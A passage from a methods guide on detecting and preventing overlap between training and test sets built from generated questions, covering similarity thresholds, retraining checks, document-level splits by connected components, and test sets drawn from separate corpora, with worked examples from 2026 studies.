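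NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a larger pipeline of this kind. It selects candidates by verbatim and semantic overlap and passes them to a language-model judge. To validate the pipeline, the team planted known contamination in the data. Verbatim overlap found 26.3% of the planted items, semantic overlap found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. There was one false alarm among 12,763 uncontaminated items.

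On the real training data, the pipeline removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09%, which implies a collection of roughly 23 million. If the false alarm rate were the same there as in the test, about 1,800 of the removals would be mistakes, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one error. The test also suggests that the pipeline misses about one contaminated item in eight. The true share could be higher, because real contamination may be harder to find than anything the test's designers thought to plant.

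The low share removed is a poor guide to what a team with generated items should expect. NVIDIA compared a huge, varied collection with outside benchmarks, whereas a random split of generated items puts questions about the same passages in both the training and test sets. A team can also check its items thoroughly, because 400 test items with 20 candidates each give a judge only 8,000 pairs to read.

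### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

A similarity threshold from another project is unreliable, because the same score means different things for different embedding models and types of text. The curve that Spiesberger and colleagues found for programming problems might be quite different for questions about manuals. A team can draw its own curve by labelling a sample.

The team first finds the ten closest training items for each test item and sorts the test items into bands by their highest similarity. It then draws a random sample from every band, including the lowest. Two people mark each sampled test item as overlapping if learning the answer to any of its ten candidates would be enough to answer it. They should label some of the same items, to show how often they agree. Here is an invented result for the 400 test items about maintenance manuals:

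| Highest similarity | Test items | Overlapping in the labelled sample | Estimated overlapping items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 110 | 20% | 22 |
| Below 0.7 | 150 | 5% | 8 |

About 124 test items (31%) overlap with training items. A threshold of 0.8 would flag 140 items and catch 76% of the overlapping ones, and about two thirds of the flagged items would overlap. A threshold of 0.7 would catch 94%, but more than half of the 250 flagged items would not overlap.

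The right threshold depends on what the team will do with the flagged items. If a judge model or a person will review them, a low threshold only adds reviewing time. Deleting them all without review is riskier, because it could remove the questions about common subjects and leave an unrepresentative test. A team that only wants to know how much overlap there is doesn't need a threshold, because the labelled sample already gives an estimate.

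The lowest band needs the most care. If the labellers find two overlapping items among 40, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%, or between 1 and 25 of the 150 items. Skipping this band would make the threshold look better than it is, because the overlapping items it misses would not be counted.

### Why similarity does not prove leakage

High similarity between two items does not mean that training on one helps the model answer the other. The band saw question is an example. In the fine-tuning experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on items that were similar but not duplicates produced no clear gain.

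*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible explanation. The team compared generated training data for medicine and the humanities with validation questions, using both embeddings and gradients. Gradients show how training on an item would change the model's weights. Training sets whose gradients were close to those of the validation questions gave better results, while closeness in embeddings often failed to predict any gain. Two items can be about the same subject and still change the weights in different ways. The team was looking for useful training data rather than leaks, and it compared whole sets of items, so the result doesn't show that gradients could identify individual duplicates.

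Low similarity does not prove independence either. In *MathAgent*, Yu, Rao and colleagues (2026) generated mathematics problems for training and cite a similarity analysis as evidence that contamination did not cause their gains. Such an analysis would miss overlap if its similarity measure could not recognise the same problem in different words.

### Accuracy by similarity to the training set

The simplest way to check whether overlap affects the score is to plot accuracy against each test item's similarity to its nearest training item. Evaluators sort the test items by similarity, divide them into groups, and calculate the model's accuracy in each group. If overlap inflates the score, accuracy should rise with similarity.

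The curve may also rise because the overlapping items are easier. To check this, the team can plot the same curve for a comparison model fine-tuned on items from unrelated documents.

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 90% of the most similar items correctly and 50% of the least similar, while the comparison model answers 30% and 20%. Difficulty would then account for about 10 points of the 40-point gap, which leaves 30 points for overlap. This assumes that a difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not hold if either model scores close to 0% or 100%.

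The reactor exam study includes a two-group version of this check. Of the 697 scored exam questions, 124 had no exact match in the question banks. The exam writers modify some bank questions instead of copying them, so the team compared the three-letter sequences in these 124 questions with those in the training questions. For 62, the highest similarity was above 0.90, and for another 31 it was between 0.75 and 0.90. Some of the matches were almost identical, while others differed in substance.

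Leaving out all 93 questions raised the best model's accuracy only slightly, from 79.77% to 79.80%. The model must therefore have answered about 79.6% of the 93 correctly, much the same as the rest. With those questions left out, it passed nine of the 14 exams instead of eight.

This is reassuring about those 93 questions but less so about the whole exam. Of the remaining 604 questions, 573 had exact copies in the banks. The team removed those copies from training but did not check for modified versions. If any were left, both groups contained overlap, and comparing them would show little difference.

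The plot can be flat for other reasons too. The similarity measure may miss the overlap, or nearly every test item may overlap. Training may also raise accuracy on all questions from the same generator, as it did with the murder mysteries, and the plot would not show that gain.

Small test sets further limit this comparison. With 100 items per group, the standard error is up to 5 points for each group's accuracy and up to 7 points for the difference between two groups. A team with 400 test items can therefore detect a large effect this way but can't rule out a moderate one.

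### Looking up the nearest training answer

Any team can check its own test questions for overlap, without training a model, by using the lookup from Lewis and colleagues, which answers each test question with the answer to the most similar training question. If the lookup scores 30%, 30% of the test can be answered by copying, and a high score on the test is weak evidence that a model can do more than copy.

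Some of the answers the lookup copies will be right by chance, so its score should also be compared with a baseline. The team can estimate this baseline by running the lookup again using only items about other documents. If the score drops from 30% to 8%, the 22-point difference comes from items about the same document as the test question. The remaining 8% may be due to common answers or to facts that several documents repeat.

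A low lookup score does not show that the test set is free of overlap. A lookup that counts shared words would match the torque question to the band saw question (Jaccard similarity 0.50) instead of the paraphrase (0.20), and would return the wrong bolt's torque. A lookup based on embeddings should do better, but it can still pick the wrong neighbour. It also gets reversed questions wrong, even if a model could use the fact in both directions.

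Long answers are harder to score because a sentence copied from a sibling may share many words with the reference answer and still be wrong. A judge should therefore decide whether the answer is correct.

A high lookup score also doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model copies training answers. In open-book testing, for example, the model may find the answer in the passage even when it has seen the same question in training. Measuring how much the model relies on the overlap requires an experiment that changes the training set.

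### Retraining without the siblings

The most direct check is to retrain the model without the siblings of some test items and see how much worse it does on those items. In the example of the 200 manuals, the team can't remove the siblings of all 400 test items at once, because about 89% of the manuals have at least one test item and only about 215 of the 1,600 training items would be left.

The team can instead choose 40 manuals at random. On average, these have 80 test items and 320 training items. One run leaves out those 320 items, and a control run leaves out 320 random items from the remaining 160 manuals. Both models then train on 1,280 items with the same settings, and the team compares their accuracy on the 80 test items. The control is necessary because training on fewer items can lower the score by itself. If the control's deletions came from all 200 manuals, it would also lose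 about a fifth of the siblings, and the experiment would understate their effect.

Suppose the model trained with the siblings answers 62% of the 80 items correctly and the model trained without them answers 52%. The siblings then inflate the score by about 10 points. Unlike the plot, this comparison uses the same questions for both models, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the result.

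Eighty items are too few to measure the 10-point difference precisely. If the two models differ on a fifth of the questions, its standard error is about 5 points. Repeating the experiment with each of the other four groups of 40 manuals would use all 400 test items and reduce the standard error to about 2 points, but it would take ten training runs in total.

Training results also vary by chance. The reactor exam study trained each fine-tuned model only once, and it gives variation between runs as the most likely explanation for differences of two to three points between them. A team that expects a small effect should therefore train each version several times. It can also reduce the noise from sampling by averaging over many answers to each question. In one experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues averaged 20 answers per question from each model, then compared the models question by question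 with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which reduces the influence of a few extreme differences by ranking them all.

Removing all the siblings takes away everything the model learned from the manual's items, including the manual's vocabulary and facts that the test question doesn't ask about. This is the right comparison for a claim about new manuals. To measure the effect of repeated facts alone, the team can add a run that leaves out only the siblings a judge marked as semantic duplicates, and a control run that leaves out the same number of other siblings. The result will depend on how many duplicates the judge misses.

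Even the full experiment can understate the inflation. If another edition of a manual remains in the training set, the model can still learn the same facts from that edition's items. Both models have also been trained on questions from the same generator, so the comparison does not measure any advantage from learning its style.

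## How should questions from a single corpus be split?

Before splitting the questions, a developer has to decide what claim the test score should support, because that claim determines whether specific wordings, whole documents or whole groups of documents must stay out of training.

### What each claim requires

The table shows four claims a team might make about a model trained on the 200 maintenance manuals.

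| Target claim | What to keep out of training | Suitable test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned these manuals | The wording of the test questions | New wordings of facts it was trained on |
| It can answer questions about new manuals | Whole manuals, with all their editions | Questions from the withheld manuals |
| It can handle new kinds of machine | Every manual for one kind of machine | Questions about lathes, if no training manual covers one |
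| It can handle other manufacturers' manuals | Every manual from one manufacturer | Questions from that manufacturer's manuals |

An item-level split suits none of these claims. In the manuals example, about 31% of the test questions share a fact with a training question, and the rest are about facts that no training question covered. The score therefore mixes recall of facts the model was trained on with guesses about facts it wasn't, in a proportion that depends on how many questions the generator wrote.

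Some teams split by a unit smaller than the document. *Small Is Enough* split by paragraph, with 414 paragraphs in training and 73 in the test set, and kept all the machine rewrites of a paragraph in the same set. Paragraphs from the same scientific paper could still land in both sets, so the test doesn't necessarily cover new papers.

Even a careful split by group measures only how well a model handles new groups of that kind. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained classifiers to predict when a language model had invented an identifier for a cyberattack technique or a software weakness. They kept all answers to one prompt in the same set, but different prompts could produce the same identifier, so an identifier could appear in both training and test sets. In one version of the experiment, they turned each identifier into a short statement,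 and more than 93% of the test statements had an exact copy in the training set. The scores therefore measure how well the classifiers handle new prompts, not new identifiers.

### Testing whether a model has learned its documents

A test of whether a model has learned certain documents should cover those documents. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small models on 9,600 question-answer pairs about energy and engineering, and separately on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles. They then asked 512 reworded questions about facts from the training pairs, without providing the source passage. The biomedical articles appeared online between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models.

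To get several wordings of a fact, the team had a language model write alternative questions for an existing answer without showing it the wording of the test question. A second model checked, among other things, that the source supported the answer, that the question did not give the answer away, and that the new wording was meaningfully different.

Three language models, including the one that had checked the questions, judged the fine-tuned models' answers. An answer counted as correct if at least two of the judges found all the core facts in it. With C correct answers after training, C₀ before training, and N test questions, the score was:

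A = 100 (C − C₀) / N

Subtracting C₀ removes credit for questions the model could already answer. Ordinary fine-tuning gained an average of 15.2 points across the three models and two subjects. The team's own method, which also trains the model to stay close to its original answers to general instructions, gained 15.5 points and did much less damage to the model's other abilities.

These scores are good evidence that the models can recall some taught facts when the wording is new, but they don't show how the models would do on new articles. They may be slightly too high as a measure of recall, because some questions hint at part of the answer. The engineering scores are also lowered because they are calculated over all 512 questions, though only 374 were eligible to be marked correct.

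The gain may also include a general improvement at answering this kind of question. In *FICTIONALQA*, accuracy rose almost as much for events withheld from training as for events included in it. A second set of questions about untaught facts would show how much of the gain came from learning the facts.

*EmbGen* (Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues, 2026) tested a related claim with a different kind of question. The team generated training items from three collections of 10 to 20 documents and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. For two of the collections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 250 test questions from the same documents. Many of these questions required facts from several chunks or documents. A different model had written the training items. For the third collection, the team used existing test questions.

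With the larger of two training budgets, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 4.2% to 28.2% on questions about 20 European cities, and from zero to 6.8% on questions about ten unrelated articles. Using a different model to write the test questions makes the training and test sets less alike in style, but they still cover the same documents.

The two studies also differ in what a wrong answer means. Every *InstructReplay* test question concerns a taught fact, so a wrong answer means that the model failed to learn the fact or could not recall it in the new wording. Lenin and colleagues' questions came from the documents, and some may concern facts that no training item covered. Their score therefore also depends on how thoroughly the generator covered the documents, which is useful to know when comparing generators.

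The way Lenin and colleagues chose the results to report is a separate problem. They tried six configurations of their generator and reported whichever scored best on the test questions. For the ten unrelated articles, the best configuration at the larger budget answered 17 of the 250 questions correctly, while the default configuration and the strongest rival method each answered nine. The reported improvement of 88.9% therefore depends entirely on choosing the configuration by its test score.

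### Is familiar material all that users need?

A maintenance department could reasonably object to withholding whole manuals. Its technicians ask only about the machines it owns, so they need the model to be accurate on familiar manuals, and a test on unfamiliar ones might lead the department to reject a useful model.

For a fixed set of documents, this is correct. But the department should describe the score as accuracy on reworded questions about manuals used in training. If it reports only "84% on held-out questions", a reader will probably expect similar accuracy on next year's machines. The department should also state whether the test covers only facts in the training items or anything in the manuals, since technicians will not know which facts the generator chose.

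A department that expects to buy new machines needs both kinds of test. It can withhold 40 manuals from training, then ask the same model reworded questions about the other 160 and ordinary questions about the 40. The two scores measure different abilities, so averaging them would bring back the ambiguity of the item-level split.

### Dividing the documents before generating questions

To support a claim about new documents, a team should divide the documents before it generates any questions:

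1. Remove duplicate documents.
2. Link documents that are related, such as editions of the same manual, and treat linked documents as one group.
3. Assign each whole group to training, validation or test.
4. Cut up the documents, generate questions and write paraphrases separately within each set.
5. Compare the finished training and test items, and deal with any remaining overlap.

Splitting the documents before generating questions matters because generation can destroy the information needed for a clean split. In the pipeline built by Lenin and colleagues, a language model extracts descriptions of people, places and other things from every chunk. The pipeline merges descriptions of the same thing, even if they come from different documents, and then ignores which chunk they came from. It writes questions from groups of similar descriptions, sometimes combining two groups. Many of the questions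 therefore have no single source document and can't be sorted by document afterwards. Running the whole pipeline separately on the training documents and the test documents would avoid this.

Paraphrasing causes a similar problem if there is no record of which original each copy came from, as Boulila and colleagues found with their Reddit posts. If the documents are divided first, every question and paraphrase goes into the same set as its document. Chen and colleagues, for example, divided their contracts before cutting them up.

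Everything else the generator receives should also come from one set. Neighbouring chunks, related passages found by search, and sample questions in the prompt can all carry test material into the training items.

Removing duplicates first prevents a copied document from landing in both sets. It also stops the generator from writing several batches of questions about the same text, which would give that text too much weight. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) did this for a collection of 298,102 Polish documents published between 1800 and 1918, on which he trained language models from scratch. He used MinHash to compare runs of five words and found 411 clusters of near-identical documents. He kept the longest document in each cluster and removed the other 418. Many were newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued under several identifiers, or scans that Google had uploaded three times.

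### Linking related documents

The documents and the links between them form a graph. A connected component of this graph is a document together with every other document that can be reached from it by following links in either direction. All the documents in a component go into the same set, either training or test.

Two documents can belong to the same component without sharing any text. Suppose manual A is an old edition of manual B, and B has a new chapter on the coolant pump that manual C reprints. A and C share no text, but if A is in the training set and C is in the test set, B will overlap with the other set whichever one it is put in. The only ways to avoid this are to keep all three manuals in the same set or to discard B.

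Now suppose that 120 of the 200 manuals have no relatives, 50 form 25 pairs of old and new editions, and 30 form 10 families of three editions. That makes 155 components. The team can shuffle them and add each one to whichever set is furthest below its intended size. Because no component has more than three manuals, the team can put about 160 manuals in training and 40 in the test set.

If the team assigned manuals individually, it would split about eight of the 25 pairs and five of the ten families between training and test. On average, about 14 of the 40 test manuals would have another edition in training.

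Questions can create links too. A question about whether the pump bolts in manual C need more torque than those in manual D draws on facts from both. If the team generated such questions before splitting, it would have to put C and D in the same component. A few of these questions would do little harm, but adding more would quickly merge the components. If 100 of the 2,000 questions each drew on two manuals picked at random, the largest component would contain roughly half of the manuals. With 200 such questions, it would contain about 178 of the 200 manuals.

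Splitting the manuals before generating questions prevents this. The generator can still combine two manuals, but only if both are in the same set, so no question draws on both training and test manuals.

Links between documents have to come from catalogue records, a comparison of the texts, or both. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, trained classifiers to predict who wrote Romanian texts and used file names to group the parts of each work, which sorted 400 files into 392 groups. File names are easy to use, but they are not enough. When the team audited a second collection, they found different texts under the same author and title, as well as several versions of the same work. They also found 385 matches with the first collection, so the two collections were not independent.

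### Finding the links that the first search missed

Kocur removed the duplicates and some documents from after 1918, then held out a random 1% of the documents from each source for testing, 2,944 in all. He then measured containment, here the share of a held-out document's five-word runs that also occurred anywhere in the training set. Containment was at least 0.9 for 51 of the held-out documents, and the highest value was 0.998.

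Most of these were documents that the first search should ideally have removed, such as the same newspaper issue under two neighbouring identifiers or the same book scanned by two libraries. The duplicate newspaper issues had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the search's threshold of 0.8. With its settings, the search would also miss 23% of pairs exactly at the threshold.

Kocur moved every held-out document with a containment of at least 0.5 back into the training set. The containment was then measured again, because each returned document adds text to the training set that may overlap with another held-out document. The highest containment fell from 0.998 to 0.896 and then to 0.495. In all, 180 documents went back to training, leaving 2,764 for testing.

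This repair preserves the training data but changes the test set. It removed about 6% of the held-out documents, and texts that publishers had reprinted or libraries had scanned twice were more likely to be removed. Deleting the overlapping training documents instead would keep the test set as it was, but it could remove a lot of training data, because the matching text may be spread over many documents.

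The audit can also miss two versions of one work, as Kocur points out. A modernised transcription and a scan in the original spelling share few runs of five words, so they could remain on opposite sides of the split. This may matter little when a language model is scored on how well it predicts text, but it matters more for questions, because the two versions contain the same facts.

A team with generated questions therefore needs to check the finished items as well as the documents, using a similarity search and a judge model. If the judge flags a few scattered pairs, the team can delete the training item in each pair, which leaves the test set unchanged. If many flagged pairs come from the same two manuals, the team has probably missed a link between them and should put both manuals in the same set. It would then have to regenerate some items and repeat the check.

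### When links join nearly everything

Adding more kinds of link makes the split stricter, but it can also connect every document, leaving no way to separate training documents from test documents. For example, every maintenance manual may contain the same warning to disconnect the power. If a shared sentence were enough to link two documents, all 200 manuals would form one component.

This happened in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, which studied an agent that converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. The team did not fine-tune the agent's language model, but the agent's memory of past conversions could help it on test cases similar to its training cases. The data consisted of 1,833 snippets of Oracle code, each paired with a related PostgreSQL example, called the target. Only 664 of the targets were distinct, and 28 of them appeared in 517 of the pairs.

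The team meant to split the pairs by documentation family, so that snippets from related documentation would stay together. The program did not apply this setting and split the pairs at random. Its leakage tests missed the mistake because they checked the Oracle snippets and the pair identifiers but not the targets. As a result, 72% of the test units shared a target with a training unit.

When the team tried grouping the pairs by both target and documentation family, 1,754 of the 1,833 pairs (96%) fell into one component. Grouping by target alone gave 664 components, the largest with 51 pairs (2.8%). The team shuffled the components and put each in whichever set was furthest below its planned share, which gave 1,097 pairs for training, 362 for validation and 374 for testing. The test set then shared no targets with the training set, but 88 of its 113 documentation families also appeared in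 the training set.

Removing only the shared targets changed the results considerably. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured how closely the output matched the target:

| Measurement | Original split | Split by target |
|---|---|---|
| Score from copying the most similar training case's target | 0.222 | 0.119 |
| Exact matches from copying | 47 of 367 | 0 of 374 |
| Average gain from the agent's memory | 0.015 | 0.005 |

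Copying beat every system that used a language model on the original split, but it lost to the language model without memory on the new one. The confidence interval for the gain from memory ran from −0.003 to 0.017, so the gain could have been zero. These averages give each group of test units equal weight. A simple average over all units gave a larger gain of 0.029, but 88% of it came from a single target shared by 42 test units.

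The targets were related examples from the documentation rather than real translations, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the agent converts code. They do show that a partial split can be worth making, because grouping by target removed the overlap that had produced most of the apparent benefit, even though it left plenty of similar material on both sides of the split.

### Deciding that a split is infeasible

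A team that sets its criteria for a usable split after seeing the scores may be tempted to keep the grouping that gives the best result. Li and colleagues set theirs in advance. They wanted to test their classifiers on new identifiers using five-fold cross-validation, but would treat this as infeasible if the largest component covered more than 20% of the records or there were fewer than 25 components.

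Both limits suit a five-part split. Each part should hold about a fifth of the records, so a component larger than that would not fit, and 25 components allow an average of five per part. These limits are judgements, and other designs would need different ones.

Linking every record that shared a prompt or an identifier produced only 17 connected components. The largest contained 8,595 of the 8,664 records, or 99.2%. The team reported this structure but gave no score for new identifiers.

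Under the same rule, the database code can be grouped by target alone but not by target and documentation family together. The 155 groups of manuals also satisfy the rule easily, since the largest contains three manuals.

A giant component is less of a problem for a single split into training and test sets than for cross-validation, because the whole component can go into the training set. For the database code, that would leave 79 pairs for testing. But those pairs would have no link to the giant component, so they may be unusual in other ways, and a score on them might not predict performance on typical new cases.

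### Weakening the links

One option is to count only the more important links, as the database team did when it dropped documentation families. For the manuals, a team could ignore standard warnings and link two documents only if they share a substantial part of their text. It should then report what the training and test sets can still have in common.

Li and colleagues tried two weaker groupings after their strict one failed. In the first, they divided the identifiers into five fixed blocks and tested on one block at a time. They had to redefine the labels and drop 2,579 records, so they were answering a somewhat different question. In the second, they linked records through shared prompts and invented identifiers but ignored real ones. This gave 1,283 components, the largest with 4.6% of the records, but the same real identifier could still appear in both the training and test sets. The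 grouping also depended on which answers were wrong, which could bias the results in an unknown direction.

The choice of grouping affected one of the main conclusions. The team built a detector that combined several kinds of information about a response, including the language model's internal activations. When they grouped the records by prompt alone, this detector beat each kind of output information they tested on its own. When they also linked records through invented identifiers, it no longer did so reliably. A developer who tries several groupings should therefore report all the results, because the most favourable result may come from the least demanding grouping.

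### Discarding the items that join the groups

A giant component often consists of several dense clusters with a few links between them. Removing the documents or items that create those links can make a split possible. In the example with manuals A, B and C, discarding B would let A and C go into different sets.

*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this. The program measures the distance between items, links those closer than a chosen threshold and finds the connected components. It can use an approximate search for near neighbours to avoid comparing every pair. If a component is too large, it uses community detection to divide the component into clusters with many internal links and few external ones. The program assigns whole clusters to training or test, then deletes every training item still linked to a test item.

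The team tested the program on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that can kill microbes or slow their growth. Two small models had to predict how strongly each peptide inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*. The team compared a random split with two splits meant to separate peptides that are at least 50% identical, one by Refnd and one by MMseqs2, a widely used clustering program for protein sequences. It matched the sizes of the training sets and repeated the experiment ten times. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured potency:

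| Model | Random split | MMseqs2 | Refnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.516 |
| Small neural network | 0.664 | 0.575 | 0.505 |

The neural network clearly outperformed the linear model with a random split, but this advantage disappeared with Refnd. A team using the random split could therefore have chosen the more complex model for no benefit on new families of peptides. Results with MMseqs2 were in between, because its shortcuts missed some similar pairs and left the two peptides in each on opposite sides of the split.

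A separate check supports the explanation that overlap raised the scores. Under a random split, the neural network's correlation was 0.729 on test peptides at least 80% identical to a training peptide, but 0.498 on those at most 50% identical. The second figure is close to the result with Refnd. However, the two groups contain different peptides, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty.

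Deleting linked items shrinks the dataset. The average sizes of the three sets after filtering add up to about 8,870 peptides, so roughly a fifth of the data was lost, although Lavertu and colleagues describe the number removed as small. With generated questions, a team can often replace deleted training items by generating more from documents that remain in training. Deleting test items would be riskier because it could make the test unrepresentative.

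This experiment did not involve language or questions. Refnd's built-in distance measures are for biological sequences, molecular structures and small molecules. Refnd also accepts other measures, but a team working with text would have to supply one that gives a small distance between different wordings of the same fact, and embeddings do this imperfectly.

### Matching the split to future use

A stricter split gives a lower score, but not always a more accurate prediction of how the model will perform in use. If most of a company's future manuals will be revisions of existing ones, a test without any revisions will be harder than the tasks the model will be used for. Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting examples typical of expected use, measuring how close each is to its nearest training item, and setting the threshold so that the test items are about as close to the training data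 as those examples are.

For the manuals, this might mean training on the older editions and testing on the newest ones. The team's claim would then be about revised manuals for machines covered in training, and it would report a separate score for machines that are new to the model. Questions about passages that did not change between editions would measure recall of the training text, so the team should also report separate accuracy for changed and unchanged passages.

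This method requires a sample of documents like those the model will face. A team that can obtain enough of them may not need to split its original corpus, because it can train on all of it and write the test questions from the new documents. That is also the remaining option when every acceptable set of links produces a giant component and deleting the connecting items would remove too much.

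## How is a test set built from a separate source corpus?

A source-level split removes most shared facts, but the documents on both sides still come from the same corpus. Suppose a few writers in the company's documentation department rewrote all 200 maintenance manuals in its house style, using the same headings, stock warnings and ways of stating a torque. The same software converted the files to text and left stray page numbers in them. If a fine-tuned model has come to depend on any of these features, testing it on 40 withheld manuals won't reveal that, because those 40 have the same features.

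A separate source corpus is a set of documents, such as another company's manuals for similar machines, that the team uses only for testing. It comes from a different source than the training documents, so its authors, house style, boilerplate and method of collection are different too. The test should be open-book, with the documents available to the model, because the model never trained on them.

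### How much can a new source lower a score?

The clearest measurement comes from a task other than question answering. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or emails with hidden instructions for an AI agent. Fomin did not fine-tune the language models.

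Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and tested the classifiers in two ways. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation mixed all the datasets, so the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUC for four language models.

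| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The classifiers had almost perfect scores under cross-validation, 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than on unseen datasets. (Fomin reports this range, but the rounded scores for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9.) The Llama-based classifier also scored 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, so those test sets did not reveal the problem either.

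Both methods test every prompt, so harder test prompts can't explain the gap. Leaving out a dataset sometimes removes a whole type of attack from training, not just a source, which may explain part of the gap. The results for unseen datasets also pool the outputs of 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt). If those outputs are on slightly different scales, the pooled AUC will be lower even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well.

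Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so under cross-validation a model can get the label right just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. This does not fully explain the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds.

To find out what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Fomin then calculated each feature's retention:

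rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A retention near 1 means no single dataset is responsible for the feature's weight. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 for Gemma.

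Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Some of the information that identifies a prompt's dataset therefore also seems to help detect attacks.

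None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap. A team therefore can't assume that training can remove a model's dependence on its sources, and needs to test for that dependence. We don't know how large the gap would be for a language model fine-tuned to answer questions.

### The steps

Building a test set of this kind for a question-answering model takes seven steps:

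1. Choose documents of a different origin on the same subject.
2. Look for text and subjects that they share with the training documents.
3. Have people or a different generator write the questions.
4. Match the question types and difficulty to those of the team's other test sets.
5. Check that each document contains the answers to its questions.
6. Choose a judge unrelated to either generator.
7. Freeze the set before training starts.

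### Where can the documents come from?

The cheapest source for a separate corpus is another organisation's existing documents. They should cover the same subject as the training corpus, because we would learn little about a model trained on maintenance manuals from a low score on tax guidance.

However, the base model may have read these documents during pretraining if the other company had put them on its website. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model should then score higher, so comparing the two removes part of the effect. It may not remove all of it, because later training can bring out the effect of earlier exposure, as Kocyigit and Yildirim found with contaminated models. The team can check for earlier exposure by asking the base model the test questions without the documents, and then report the score both with and without the questions it got right.

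Documents invented for the test can't be in the pretraining data, at least until someone publishes them. *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) uses such documents. A contractor hired people in India to write 17,954 articles, each about 1,000 words long, on imaginary events, people and places. Other workers wrote five questions per article, and a third group wrote the answers and copied the paragraphs that supported them. Together, the workers received 620 rupees per article, including quality checks. At that rate, 40 articles with 200 questions would have cost about 25,000 rupees (roughly 300 US dollars), plus the contractor's fee.

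Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 language models with the article in the prompt. The models did worse than they did on TriviaQA, whose reference documents come from Wikipedia and other websites. They suggest that models partly rely on memory instead of reading the supplied text. The two sets also differ in their documents and questions, so some of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

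Monteiro and colleagues released RepLiQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 to delay the risk that developers would train on it. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), which describes a question-answering system designed to resist manipulation, used the newest part available at the time as its main test. It also fine-tuned a small model on another part, although Monteiro and colleagues had asked users not to train on the set. Staff at one contractor wrote all five parts, and the articles in each topic were randomly divided among the parts. Training on one part and testing on another is therefore a source-level split, not a test on a separate corpus.

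*Citation Failure* (October 2025) still used RepLiQA after its last part had been released. All five parts have now been public for about a year and a half, so recent models may have seen the documents in training.

Documents published after a model's training data ended are easier to obtain, but a new document may contain old facts. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, wrote questions about two such documents, the US government's AI Action Plan and a review of research on benchmark contamination. Much of a review restates older papers that may be in the model's training data. Similarly, a new edition of a manual may repeat most of the previous one.

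The protection also depends on which model the team tests. Bommarito generated the SHELF documents after all the embedding models in his main comparison had been released. But he also tested four later language models, which may have trained on the first public version. Using the software to generate new documents to the same design would restore the protection for future models.

### Fresh questions matched to an old test

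A test set can also copy the design of an existing one as closely as possible with new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one that needed the same number of steps. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The final set, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 of 2,108 problems that remained after a quality audit and a selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers.

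Three checks suggested that the new problems were about as hard as the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication scored about the same on both sets, but this check is weak because models that old probably solved very few problems in either set.

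Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, though the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that memorisation is only part of the cause. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

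The team kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. Any model trained after publication may have been trained on its questions, and the same is true of RepLiQA.

Unlike a test set built from a separate corpus, a matched set deliberately keeps the style of the original questions. It can therefore show whether a model has memorised those questions, but not whether it depends on their style.

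### Looking for a common origin

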